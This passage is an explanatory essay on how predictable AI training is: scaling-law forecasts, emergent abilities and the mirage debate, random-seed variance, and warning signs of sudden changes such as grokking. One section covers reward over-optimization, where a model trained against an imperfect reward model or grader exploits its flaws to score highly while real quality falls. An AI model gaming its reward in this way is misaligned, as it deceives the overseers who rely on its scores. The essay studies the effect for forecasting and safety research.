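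At Chinchilla's size, the losses predicted by the original and corrected fits differ by 2%. For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the fits predict losses of 1.81 and 1.89, a difference of about 4%. They also imply different ways to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected one about 20. The error didn't affect Chinchilla's training, because DeepMind had also used two other methods that gave a ratio of about 20 and trained the model at that ratio.

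The error bars were a worse mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. As at Parkfield, a faulty calculation made a forecast look far more certain than the data justified. Error bars that are too narrow may be common. In a simulation for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extend a curve to larger amounts of compute.

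### Forecasts made in advance

The most famous loss forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI reported fitting a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. OpenAI called the forecast highly accurate but gave no figure for the error. Outsiders could not check the result because the test text was the company's private code.

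Marin, an open research project at the organization Open Athena, publishes its forecasts before training ends. The largest of its Delphi models used more than 30,000 times as much compute as the smallest. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description released with one of these models, the team forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.2% from models that used 1/300 as much compute. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that a later model of a different design, with 129 billion parameters, came within 1% of its registered forecast.

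The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to small models trained on particle-physics data, then predicts the results of five larger models trained afterwards. Tests on much smaller or older language models have gone less well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses models of 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the results of models of up to 600 million, some of which were trained on the same text up to 64 times. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses the smaller models in the public Pythia family to predict how the three largest perform on LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage. Both tests used models whose results already existed.

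| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted models | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | at least 10,000 times the compute | no figure published |
| Largest Delphi model (Marin) | 300 times the compute | 0.2% |
| Particle physics (*Predict before you train*) | up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| Small models with repeated text (*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*) | 2 to 20 times the parameters | about 8% |
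| Pythia on LAMBADA (*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*) | the three largest models, up to 12 billion parameters | 6% to 10% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most of the loss is the floor, which no model can reduce. According to the published Chinchilla values, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81, or about 6%. An error of 8% would be larger than that improvement, and an error of 1% would be about a sixth of it. The Delphi result is still good when its error is compared with the improvement instead of the total loss.

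Marin's largest test so far is a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. Training it took about 25 times as much compute as training the largest Delphi model, by the usual rule that compute is about six times the active parameters times the tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's final score on Paloma, a standard test of text prediction. A couple of weeks into the run, Hall wrote that training was going "almost boringly well" and matching the predictions. The run finished on 5 November, less than three months after it began.

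A loss forecast can span a large increase in compute, but it typically covers only one training run, which lasts a few months. It depends on the developers carrying out the plan, and it cannot be used to predict what a better training method will achieve in two years.

Forecasters can also predict the rest of a run from its beginning. In one example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5 used the first 20% of a very small model's loss curve to predict eight later points. Its average error was 0.58 when it was given only the curve, and 0.045 when it was also given a description of the model and its training. Repeating the last known value gave an average error of 1.24.

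### Where the curves break

Developers spent two years building language models that were too large for their data, because they followed a scaling law whose smooth curve didn't reveal the error. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan estimated that the best number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of compute, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should build a model 29 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.5, which means a model only ten times larger and ten times as much data. They tested this with Chinchilla, a smaller model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, and beat it on the great majority of tasks.

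*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarizes later research that traced the disagreement to mundane choices, including how to count parameters, how long to spend raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and whether to retune the settings for each model size. Both curves fit the models they were based on. But a scaling law describes one training recipe, so a developer can't tell from it whether a better recipe exists.

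Bad tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no curve was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one. A curve appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, so smaller models need more careful tuning.

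Even with good tuning, the floor is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on fresh samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. Leaving the floor out doesn't solve the problem, because the formula then implies that the loss can fall to zero. In the Pythia test, a formula without a floor had an error of 22%.

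The choice of small models can also make a forecast unreliable. If every small model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as many developers prefer, D is always 20N. Because α and β are nearly equal, the model-size and data penalties then shrink at nearly the same rate, and any mixture of the two fits the results about equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fitted values unstable. The forecast may still hold for a larger model with the same ratio, but it can fail for a model with much more data per parameter.

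Changing the data during training shifts the loss curve, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports two data changes and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once, all in a single run. Training losses from before and after such a change are not comparable, which is a good reason to forecast the score on a fixed test such as Paloma instead.

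The loss sometimes spikes in ways the smooth curve doesn't predict. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps. The team changed the model partway through training. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the spikes then stopped, and the loss returned to its expected path within about ten billion tokens.

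### Reward over-optimization

Some quantities more closely related to alignment also follow smooth curves. The best-studied one describes the effect of training a model against an imperfect grader. People are too slow to grade millions of answers, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so with enough training the language model will produce answers that score well but that people don't like.

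Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

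Their measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over the answers. Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of this number, and tested two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which gives a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other was reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each:

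best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's flaws erode that benefit. In both formulas, the gain rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.83 with 10 answers to choose from, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

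Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies gave higher peaks. In this set-up, a form of misalignment is weather-like, and researchers could forecast its peak from smaller experiments. Outside the laboratory there is no gold model, so developers would have to find the curve with human judgements, which are slow and noisy. Human judges may also reward answers that only look good.

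The same shape appeared in later tests under other conditions. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Quality still declined as the model moved further from its starting point, often before it had gone through the training data once. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, practically eliminated the decline for best-of-n by using several reward models and penalizing answers on which the models disagreed. This worked even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

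Heavy-tailed errors are a stronger objection to relying on the curve. Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing KL divergence, on the assumption that a model close to its starting point can't go far wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this can fail completely. Suppose that errors in the proxy score follow a power law with tail exponent 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and that the language model shifts one in a thousand of its answers to ones with errors above a million. The average proxy score rises by at least about 1,000, but the KL divergence rises by at most 0.001 × 1.5 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.02. The penalty therefore barely changes, even though the answers may be no better than before. If the errors have a light tail, such as an exponential one, the same shift raises the KL divergence roughly in proportion to the proxy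 score. Kwa and colleagues examined existing reward models and found that their errors looked light-tailed, which fits the orderly curves that Gao and colleagues saw. Future graders' errors may not be light-tailed, particularly if a flaw in a grading program lets a model get an enormous score.

### Reinforcement learning compute

Developers now spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, often on mathematics or programming tasks where a computer can check the answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out whether the results follow a predictable curve. They fitted the share of test problems a model solves to an S-curve:

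R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the score's ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters and correctly predicted its scores up to 100,000. For a larger model, they extended the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

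This is a real forecast, but it extrapolates much less far than the ones for loss. It covers a factor of two or three in compute, partly on the flat end of the curve. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, it reaches 56.4% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 58.1% at 100,000. A forecast of no change would be wrong by less than two percentage points, about the same as the uncertainty that Khatri and colleagues give for the ceiling.

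Khatri and colleagues' more useful finding is that training recipes differ in their performance ceilings. Many popular tricks change only how quickly a model approaches its ceiling, and some recipes that lead early end up with lower performance. A straight-line trend hides these differences. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes long "log-linear" gains from reinforcement learning, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The middle of an S-curve looks the same, so measurements from the middle alone reveal little about where the ceiling is. Khatri and colleagues tested on the same kind of problems they used for training, so their curve doesn't predict performance on other tasks or whether the model has learned to exploit its grader.

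### What a loss forecast leaves out

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, is an early account of the gap between loss and behaviour. They argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with unpredictable abilities and outputs. The predictable loss encourages companies to invest, because they can be confident that a larger model will be better in general, but the unpredictable abilities and outputs make it hard to know what they will be releasing. Users can type anything into a language model, so developers may not discover an ability or a harmful behaviour until someone happens to ask for it.

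The averaging that makes loss predictable also hides these details. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) finds that extra compute improves some subjects more than others, although the average loss falls smoothly. Averaging hides changes in rare behaviour even more. Suppose that one token in a million marks a point where a model could begin to do something dangerous, and that the probability that it does so rises from one in a million to one in two. If the test text contains the dangerous continuation each time, the average loss changes by only about 0.000013. This is some 300 times smaller than an error of 0.2%, the best result in the table above, so a developer could forecast the loss almost perfectly without detecting the change.

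An average score has a similar weakness, even when it measures something people care about. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance. One gets worse in a simple way as roads become more winding, and another as fog thickens, so a passenger can tell when to avoid them. Two others fail without such a simple pattern. The average doesn't show which of the six are safe to use with care.

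Loss does carry some information about abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite earlier evidence that models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when no one could have predicted those abilities. This relationship breaks down when the data changes, as it usually does from one generation of models to the next. Even when the data stays the same, a forecaster has to know which abilities correspond to a loss that no model has yet reached. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them.

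## From smooth loss to sudden abilities

As models get larger, their loss falls smoothly, but their score on a particular task can stay flat and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a developer could train a model that is dangerous in a way the developer's smaller models didn't suggest.

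Researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps are real and whether anyone could have predicted them. These are separate questions, because a sudden change can still be predictable. Water, for example, starts to boil abruptly, but we can predict when by measuring its temperature.

### Jumps in the early results

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of language models and plotted each model's score against its training compute. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² training operations (13 billion parameters), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models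 with up to about 10²² operations scored no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher.

Another test, on the meanings of words in context, shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's later PaLM model, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the design changes they had suggested.

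These plots have few points. PaLM came in only three sizes, each about eight times larger than the last, so a steep but continuous rise between two sizes would look like a jump. The size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues pointed out that smaller models could gain an ability through better training data.

### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is 50 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

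P(all 50 right) = p^50

When p is 0.90, the success rate is 0.5%. It rises to 8% when p is 0.95 and 61% when p is 0.99. Because the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of p, the success rate also equals exp(−50 × loss). The table shows what happens if every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 50 | Chance that all 50 are right |
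|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 16.5 | 1 in 500 million |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 9.1 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 99% | 0.6 | 54% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last, but the success rate looks like zero for three rows and then rises sharply. Short tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time.

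Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, instead of marking it right or wrong, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the right-or-wrong scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

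Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified there occurred under two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, or the highest probability on the right option. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two rules. The arithmetic results are better evidence, because only the scoring changed. The team also deliberately produced jumps in image models, which were not known for them, for example by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a chosen cut-off.

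The assumption of independent errors is wrong, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. Errors tend to cluster, since a model that has misunderstood a problem will get many tokens wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either everything right or everything wrong, the success rate is p and there is no jump. Real tasks fall in between, so p^50 overstates how sharp the rise will be. Schaeffer and colleagues also said that they were explaining only some of the reported emergent abilities and were not ruling out that models can have them.

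### Smooth in hindsight

The strict score is often the one that matters. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38, and any partial credit would be arbitrary. The strict score also matters for many harms. Someone who follows a 50-step plan for an attack and gets one step wrong may achieve nothing, so the chance of getting every step right is a better measure of the danger than the average number of mistakes.

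Even so, the number of steps does not determine how dangerous a model is, because people can use the same model in different ways. Suppose a model gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, its chance of success at each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 50 rises from 0.5% to 61%. A tool that lets a model check its work can therefore cause a jump in its success rate without any change to the model.

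A smooth score is valuable if forecasters can use it to predict the strict one. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers improved even among models that scored near chance, but they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise. In the later essay, Wei had still seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such a forecast, and called it an open question. The mirage argument shows that a smooth curve existed, but researchers drew most of these curves after the larger models had been trained.

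Forecasting the success rate beforehand is harder, partly because the formula magnifies errors. If a developer predicts a loss of 0.1 per token and is off by 10% either way, the success rate on 50 tokens could be from 0.4% to 1.1%. The developer also needs correct answers to measure the loss on, which may not exist for a task that no model or person has done. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes a related point with the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle, whose jump height improves gradually while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can measure the height, but for many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, nobody knows how to break them into measurable parts until someone has solved them.

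### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers switch to a smoother score. Wei's example is a BIG-Bench task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide more systematic evidence. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its training loss instead of its size. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two multiple-choice exams and two sets of mathematics word problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then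 began to climb.

Du and colleagues checked the two exams with smoother scores. The probability that a model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, improved earlier, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it still can't tell which option is right. Du and colleagues found that the early improvement never got past this level. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to remove jumps in LaMDA's results, and some of that smoothness may have had the same cause.

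Scores on the four tests stay flat until the loss falls below 2.2, then rise gradually. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on these tests. A forecaster extrapolating from only those 28 models would have predicted no improvement.

Once researchers know the threshold, they can use the loss formula to calculate how large a model must be to cross it. But they learn the threshold from models that have already crossed it, and the figure of 2.2 holds only for that training text and that way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues also say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

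### How many tasks improve predictably

The debate about emergence began with striking examples, which say little about how common irregular improvement is. The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined in 2025, of which 18 (39%) improved predictably with loss, give a rough idea. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 tasks fell into five groups:

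| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but the points are widely scattered |
| Trendless | It shows no clear trend |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-curve, nearly flat and then steep |

Only the breakthrough pattern resembles emergence, so the 61% figure is not the share of abilities that are emergent. The test checked whether a line fitted existing results, so it doesn't show that forecasters could have predicted the other 39% in advance.

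Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found different trends on three tasks. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, improved cleanly in one group's results but changed direction in the other's, where the questions had fewer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues excluded another of the ten, SIQA, from their analysis because a version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

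The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models appeared better when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same in both comparisons.

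This is partly good news for forecasters, because they can use more questions, a wider range of models and accurate answer keys. Lourie and colleagues compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. For now, a forecaster should check that a task has a regular trend before extrapolating it, but a new dangerous ability may have no trend to check.

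### The role of chance in training

Most plots of ability against size use one model per size. But two training runs with the same model design and data do not produce the same model, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training runs many times with different seeds to see how much the results varied.

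In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that did badly. Larger networks were more likely to be in the successful group. The most common result jumped abruptly at a certain size, but the average and the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy rose more smoothly.

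The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as the model improves, so strict scoring did not create them. In a similar experiment on counting, they found one seed that gave a sudden breakthrough as the networks grew and another that gave a nearly straight line.

A made-up example shows how this can produce several of the patterns Lourie and colleagues found. Suppose a model's chance of acquiring an ability rises in equal steps across five increasing sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a researcher trains one model at each size. The researcher has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean breakthrough, which could come at any of the four larger sizes, and a 41% chance of seeing the ability appear, disappear and perhaps appear again. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five models succeed or all five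 fail.

Zhao and colleagues also tested language models. Training large ones from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the parameters near the output with random values and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU questions, the smaller models split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25% or more. The larger models all scored around 25% or better.

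This experiment is weaker evidence than the arithmetic one. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero has failed to answer in the required format. The split was therefore mainly between models that had learned to give a valid answer and models that hadn't, and we can learn little from it about sudden gains in knowledge.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, based on sentence structure, and an incorrect rule based only on word order. Test sentences for which the two rules gave different answers showed which rule each model had learned. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they had learned neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned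 the wrong rule. The larger models were each more consistent in their own behaviour but differed more from one another.

### Forecasting the odds of a breakthrough

Of all the results on emergent abilities, these come closest to an earthquake forecast. Zhao and colleagues could estimate how often training at a given size would produce the ability, but they could not predict from size alone whether the next run would. Such an estimate allows the same sort of calculation that USGS makes for San Francisco. If ten companies each do one training run, and each run independently has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one company gets it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, though nobody could predict which one.

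The comparison with earthquakes has limits. Earthquake sizes follow a power law, whereas these models fell into two groups. Seismologists use frequent small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones, but a researcher would have to use small models to estimate the odds of success for large models, and those odds do not always change gradually. In the addition experiment, no network with one or two layers learned to handle longer numbers, but some with three layers did, so extrapolating from the shallower networks would have put the odds at zero. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. The minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a single failed run at a given size is poor evidence that models of that size can't learn something.

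Unlike seismologists, researchers can repeat the experiment, though the odds of an ability appearing are easiest to measure in small models, where they matter least. If 10% of training runs produce the ability, 200 runs can estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But a company that trains its largest model once gets only one result. Even if it trained five and the true rate was 10%, all five would lack the ability 59% of the time.

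### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, which gives forecasters more information. Du and colleagues found this pattern across models of different sizes, so a small model trained on a lot of text could match a larger one trained on less.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. It used more than 6,000 checkpoints and varied one feature of the training at a time. Changing the training text shifted the relationship substantially. Changing the model's size, the training settings or how text is divided into tokens made little difference. Even replacing the standard transformer with Mamba, which processes text very differently, had little effect.

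Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters on the same collection of text and gave them six multiple-choice tests. For each test, the results lay along a single, sometimes noisy curve, whatever the model's size, design or length of training. The curves differed greatly between tests, and some went down as well as up.

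This helps a developer choose between two designs without knowing the shape of the curves. If both learn from the same text and one reaches each loss with less compute, it also reaches each ability with less compute, including any that nobody has thought to test.

The link between loss and ability also allows a limited kind of forecast. Suppose a model with a loss of 1.9 can do something dangerous. Anyone training a new model on the same text can forecast when its loss will reach 1.9 and expect the dangerous ability at about that point, whatever the model's size. This makes a sudden ability weather-like for every developer except the first to reach that loss. The first developer has no earlier model to consult and may find that the curve of ability against loss bends, as it did at a loss of 2.2 for Du and colleagues.

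Such forecasts fail when the training text changes. Developers also train their models in other ways before release, and Du and colleagues note that fine-tuning models to follow instructions can raise their scores on MMLU and on mathematics problems. Two released models could therefore have quite different abilities even if they had the same loss before this additional training.

Measuring abilities by loss can also make the correspondence look more useful than it is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their curves fitted well even for a science test where the Mamba model never beat chance. A forecaster could have accurately predicted the model's loss on the right answers without learning when it would start to choose them.

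The experiments with random seeds suggest there may be exceptions even when the text stays the same. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the 80 models' training losses formed a single smooth peak, while their losses on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues included models with different seeds, which lay on the same curve, but they tested these on standard benchmarks, not on problems designed to show which of two rules a model had learned. Lourie and colleagues kept the seeds fixed. To find out how often large models with the same data and loss end up with different abilities, someone would have to train the same large model dozens of times.

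## Whether sudden changes in training can be seen coming

A developer who trains a large model only once would like to see warning signs of a sudden change during that run. Some abrupt changes in nature have warning signs, and the best understood are those described by the theory of tipping points.

### Critical slowing down

A ball sits at the bottom of a bowl on a shaking table. After each knock it rolls back to the bottom, and the shallower the bowl, the longer this takes. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball returns more and more slowly, until nothing holds it and it rolls away. Physicists call this loss of stability a bifurcation, and they call the slower recovery before it critical slowing down.

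In the simplest model, a quantity x drifts back towards its resting value at a rate k while random noise of strength σ pushes it around. Then

variance of x = σ² / (2k)

correlation between x now and x after a time t = exp(−kt)

When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance becomes ten times larger, and the correlation between one measurement and the next (t = 1), called the autocorrelation, rises from 0.37 to 0.90. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* lists rising variance and rising autocorrelation among the signs that many otherwise different systems share, so an observer can look for them without understanding the system in detail.

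The signs are harder to read than the formulas suggest. When k is 0.1, successive measurements are so strongly correlated that 100 of them estimate the variance only as well as 10 independent ones would, with an error of about 45%. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of ocean currents, calculates that if detecting the rise in variance takes 50 years of data, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes about 75. The two signs can also disagree. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system*, variance gave a warning, but autocorrelation fell when only background noise was present.

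Other transitions give no such sign. A hard enough knock can throw the ball out of a bowl that hasn't flattened, and k stays the same until that happens. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* adds that a noisy system approaching a bifurcation will probably leave its state before reaching it. Slowing down also doesn't precede a jump imposed from outside, such as a switch to new training data halfway through a run. False alarms are possible too, because more noise raises the variance even if k is constant, and changing the learning rate changes the noise in training.

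### Grokking: a slow drift or a lucky knock?

The standard laboratory example of a sudden change in training is grokking. A network memorizes its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly learns to handle them. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (modulo 97, 60 + 50 is 13). During the long wait, a network that is about to grok and one that never will both score perfectly on their training examples and poorly on new ones.

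*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking to noise in training. Each training step normally uses a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise eventually pushes the network over a barrier, out of a state where it would otherwise stay. In this theory, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size would turn a wait of 1,000 steps into one of about a million. Grokking would then be earthquake-like, with no slowing down beforehand to warn of it.

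Some experiments point the other way. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained a one-layer transformer (the design behind most language models) to add modulo 97. Every step used all the training examples, so there was no batch noise, but the network still grokked. Over three random seeds, the wait averaged 8,900 steps, with a standard deviation of 864, or about 10% of the average. If grokking were a memoryless escape, like the arrival of independent earthquakes, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. Yang repeated this with six strengths of weight decay, a steady pull that shrinks the parameters towards zero, and the standard deviation was never more than 31% of the average. Three runs per setting are not many, but the results look more like a slow drift than a chance escape.

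### Avalanches around grokking

Another possibility is that grokking resembles a large avalanche in a sandpile. The physicist Ping Wang tested this in two papers from April 2026. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* studied small networks learning XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* extended the work to transformers learning addition modulo 59.

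Wang computes avalanches from the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the error. Wang places the parameters on an artificial network of random links and applies a rule adapted from the Olami-Feder-Christensen earthquake model. The threshold is set so that the largest 10% of the numbers are above it. Each parameter above the threshold passes 30% of its number to its neighbours in equal shares, which can push some of them over the threshold too. The avalanche's size is the number of these transfers over at most 20 rounds.

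Wang then compared networks of different sizes to measure how the largest avalanche grows with the number of parameters N, a method called finite-size scaling. If it grows as N^D, a D of 1 means that the largest avalanche is ten times as large in a network with ten times the parameters.

| | XOR | Addition modulo 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | eight sizes, 81 to 2,001 parameters, six seeds each | six sizes, 6,635 to 115,003 parameters |
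| D before the transition | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| D after the transition | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Growth of the largest avalanche with ten times the parameters, before | 7.9 times | 13.2 times |
| The same, after | 15.8 times | 8.3 times |

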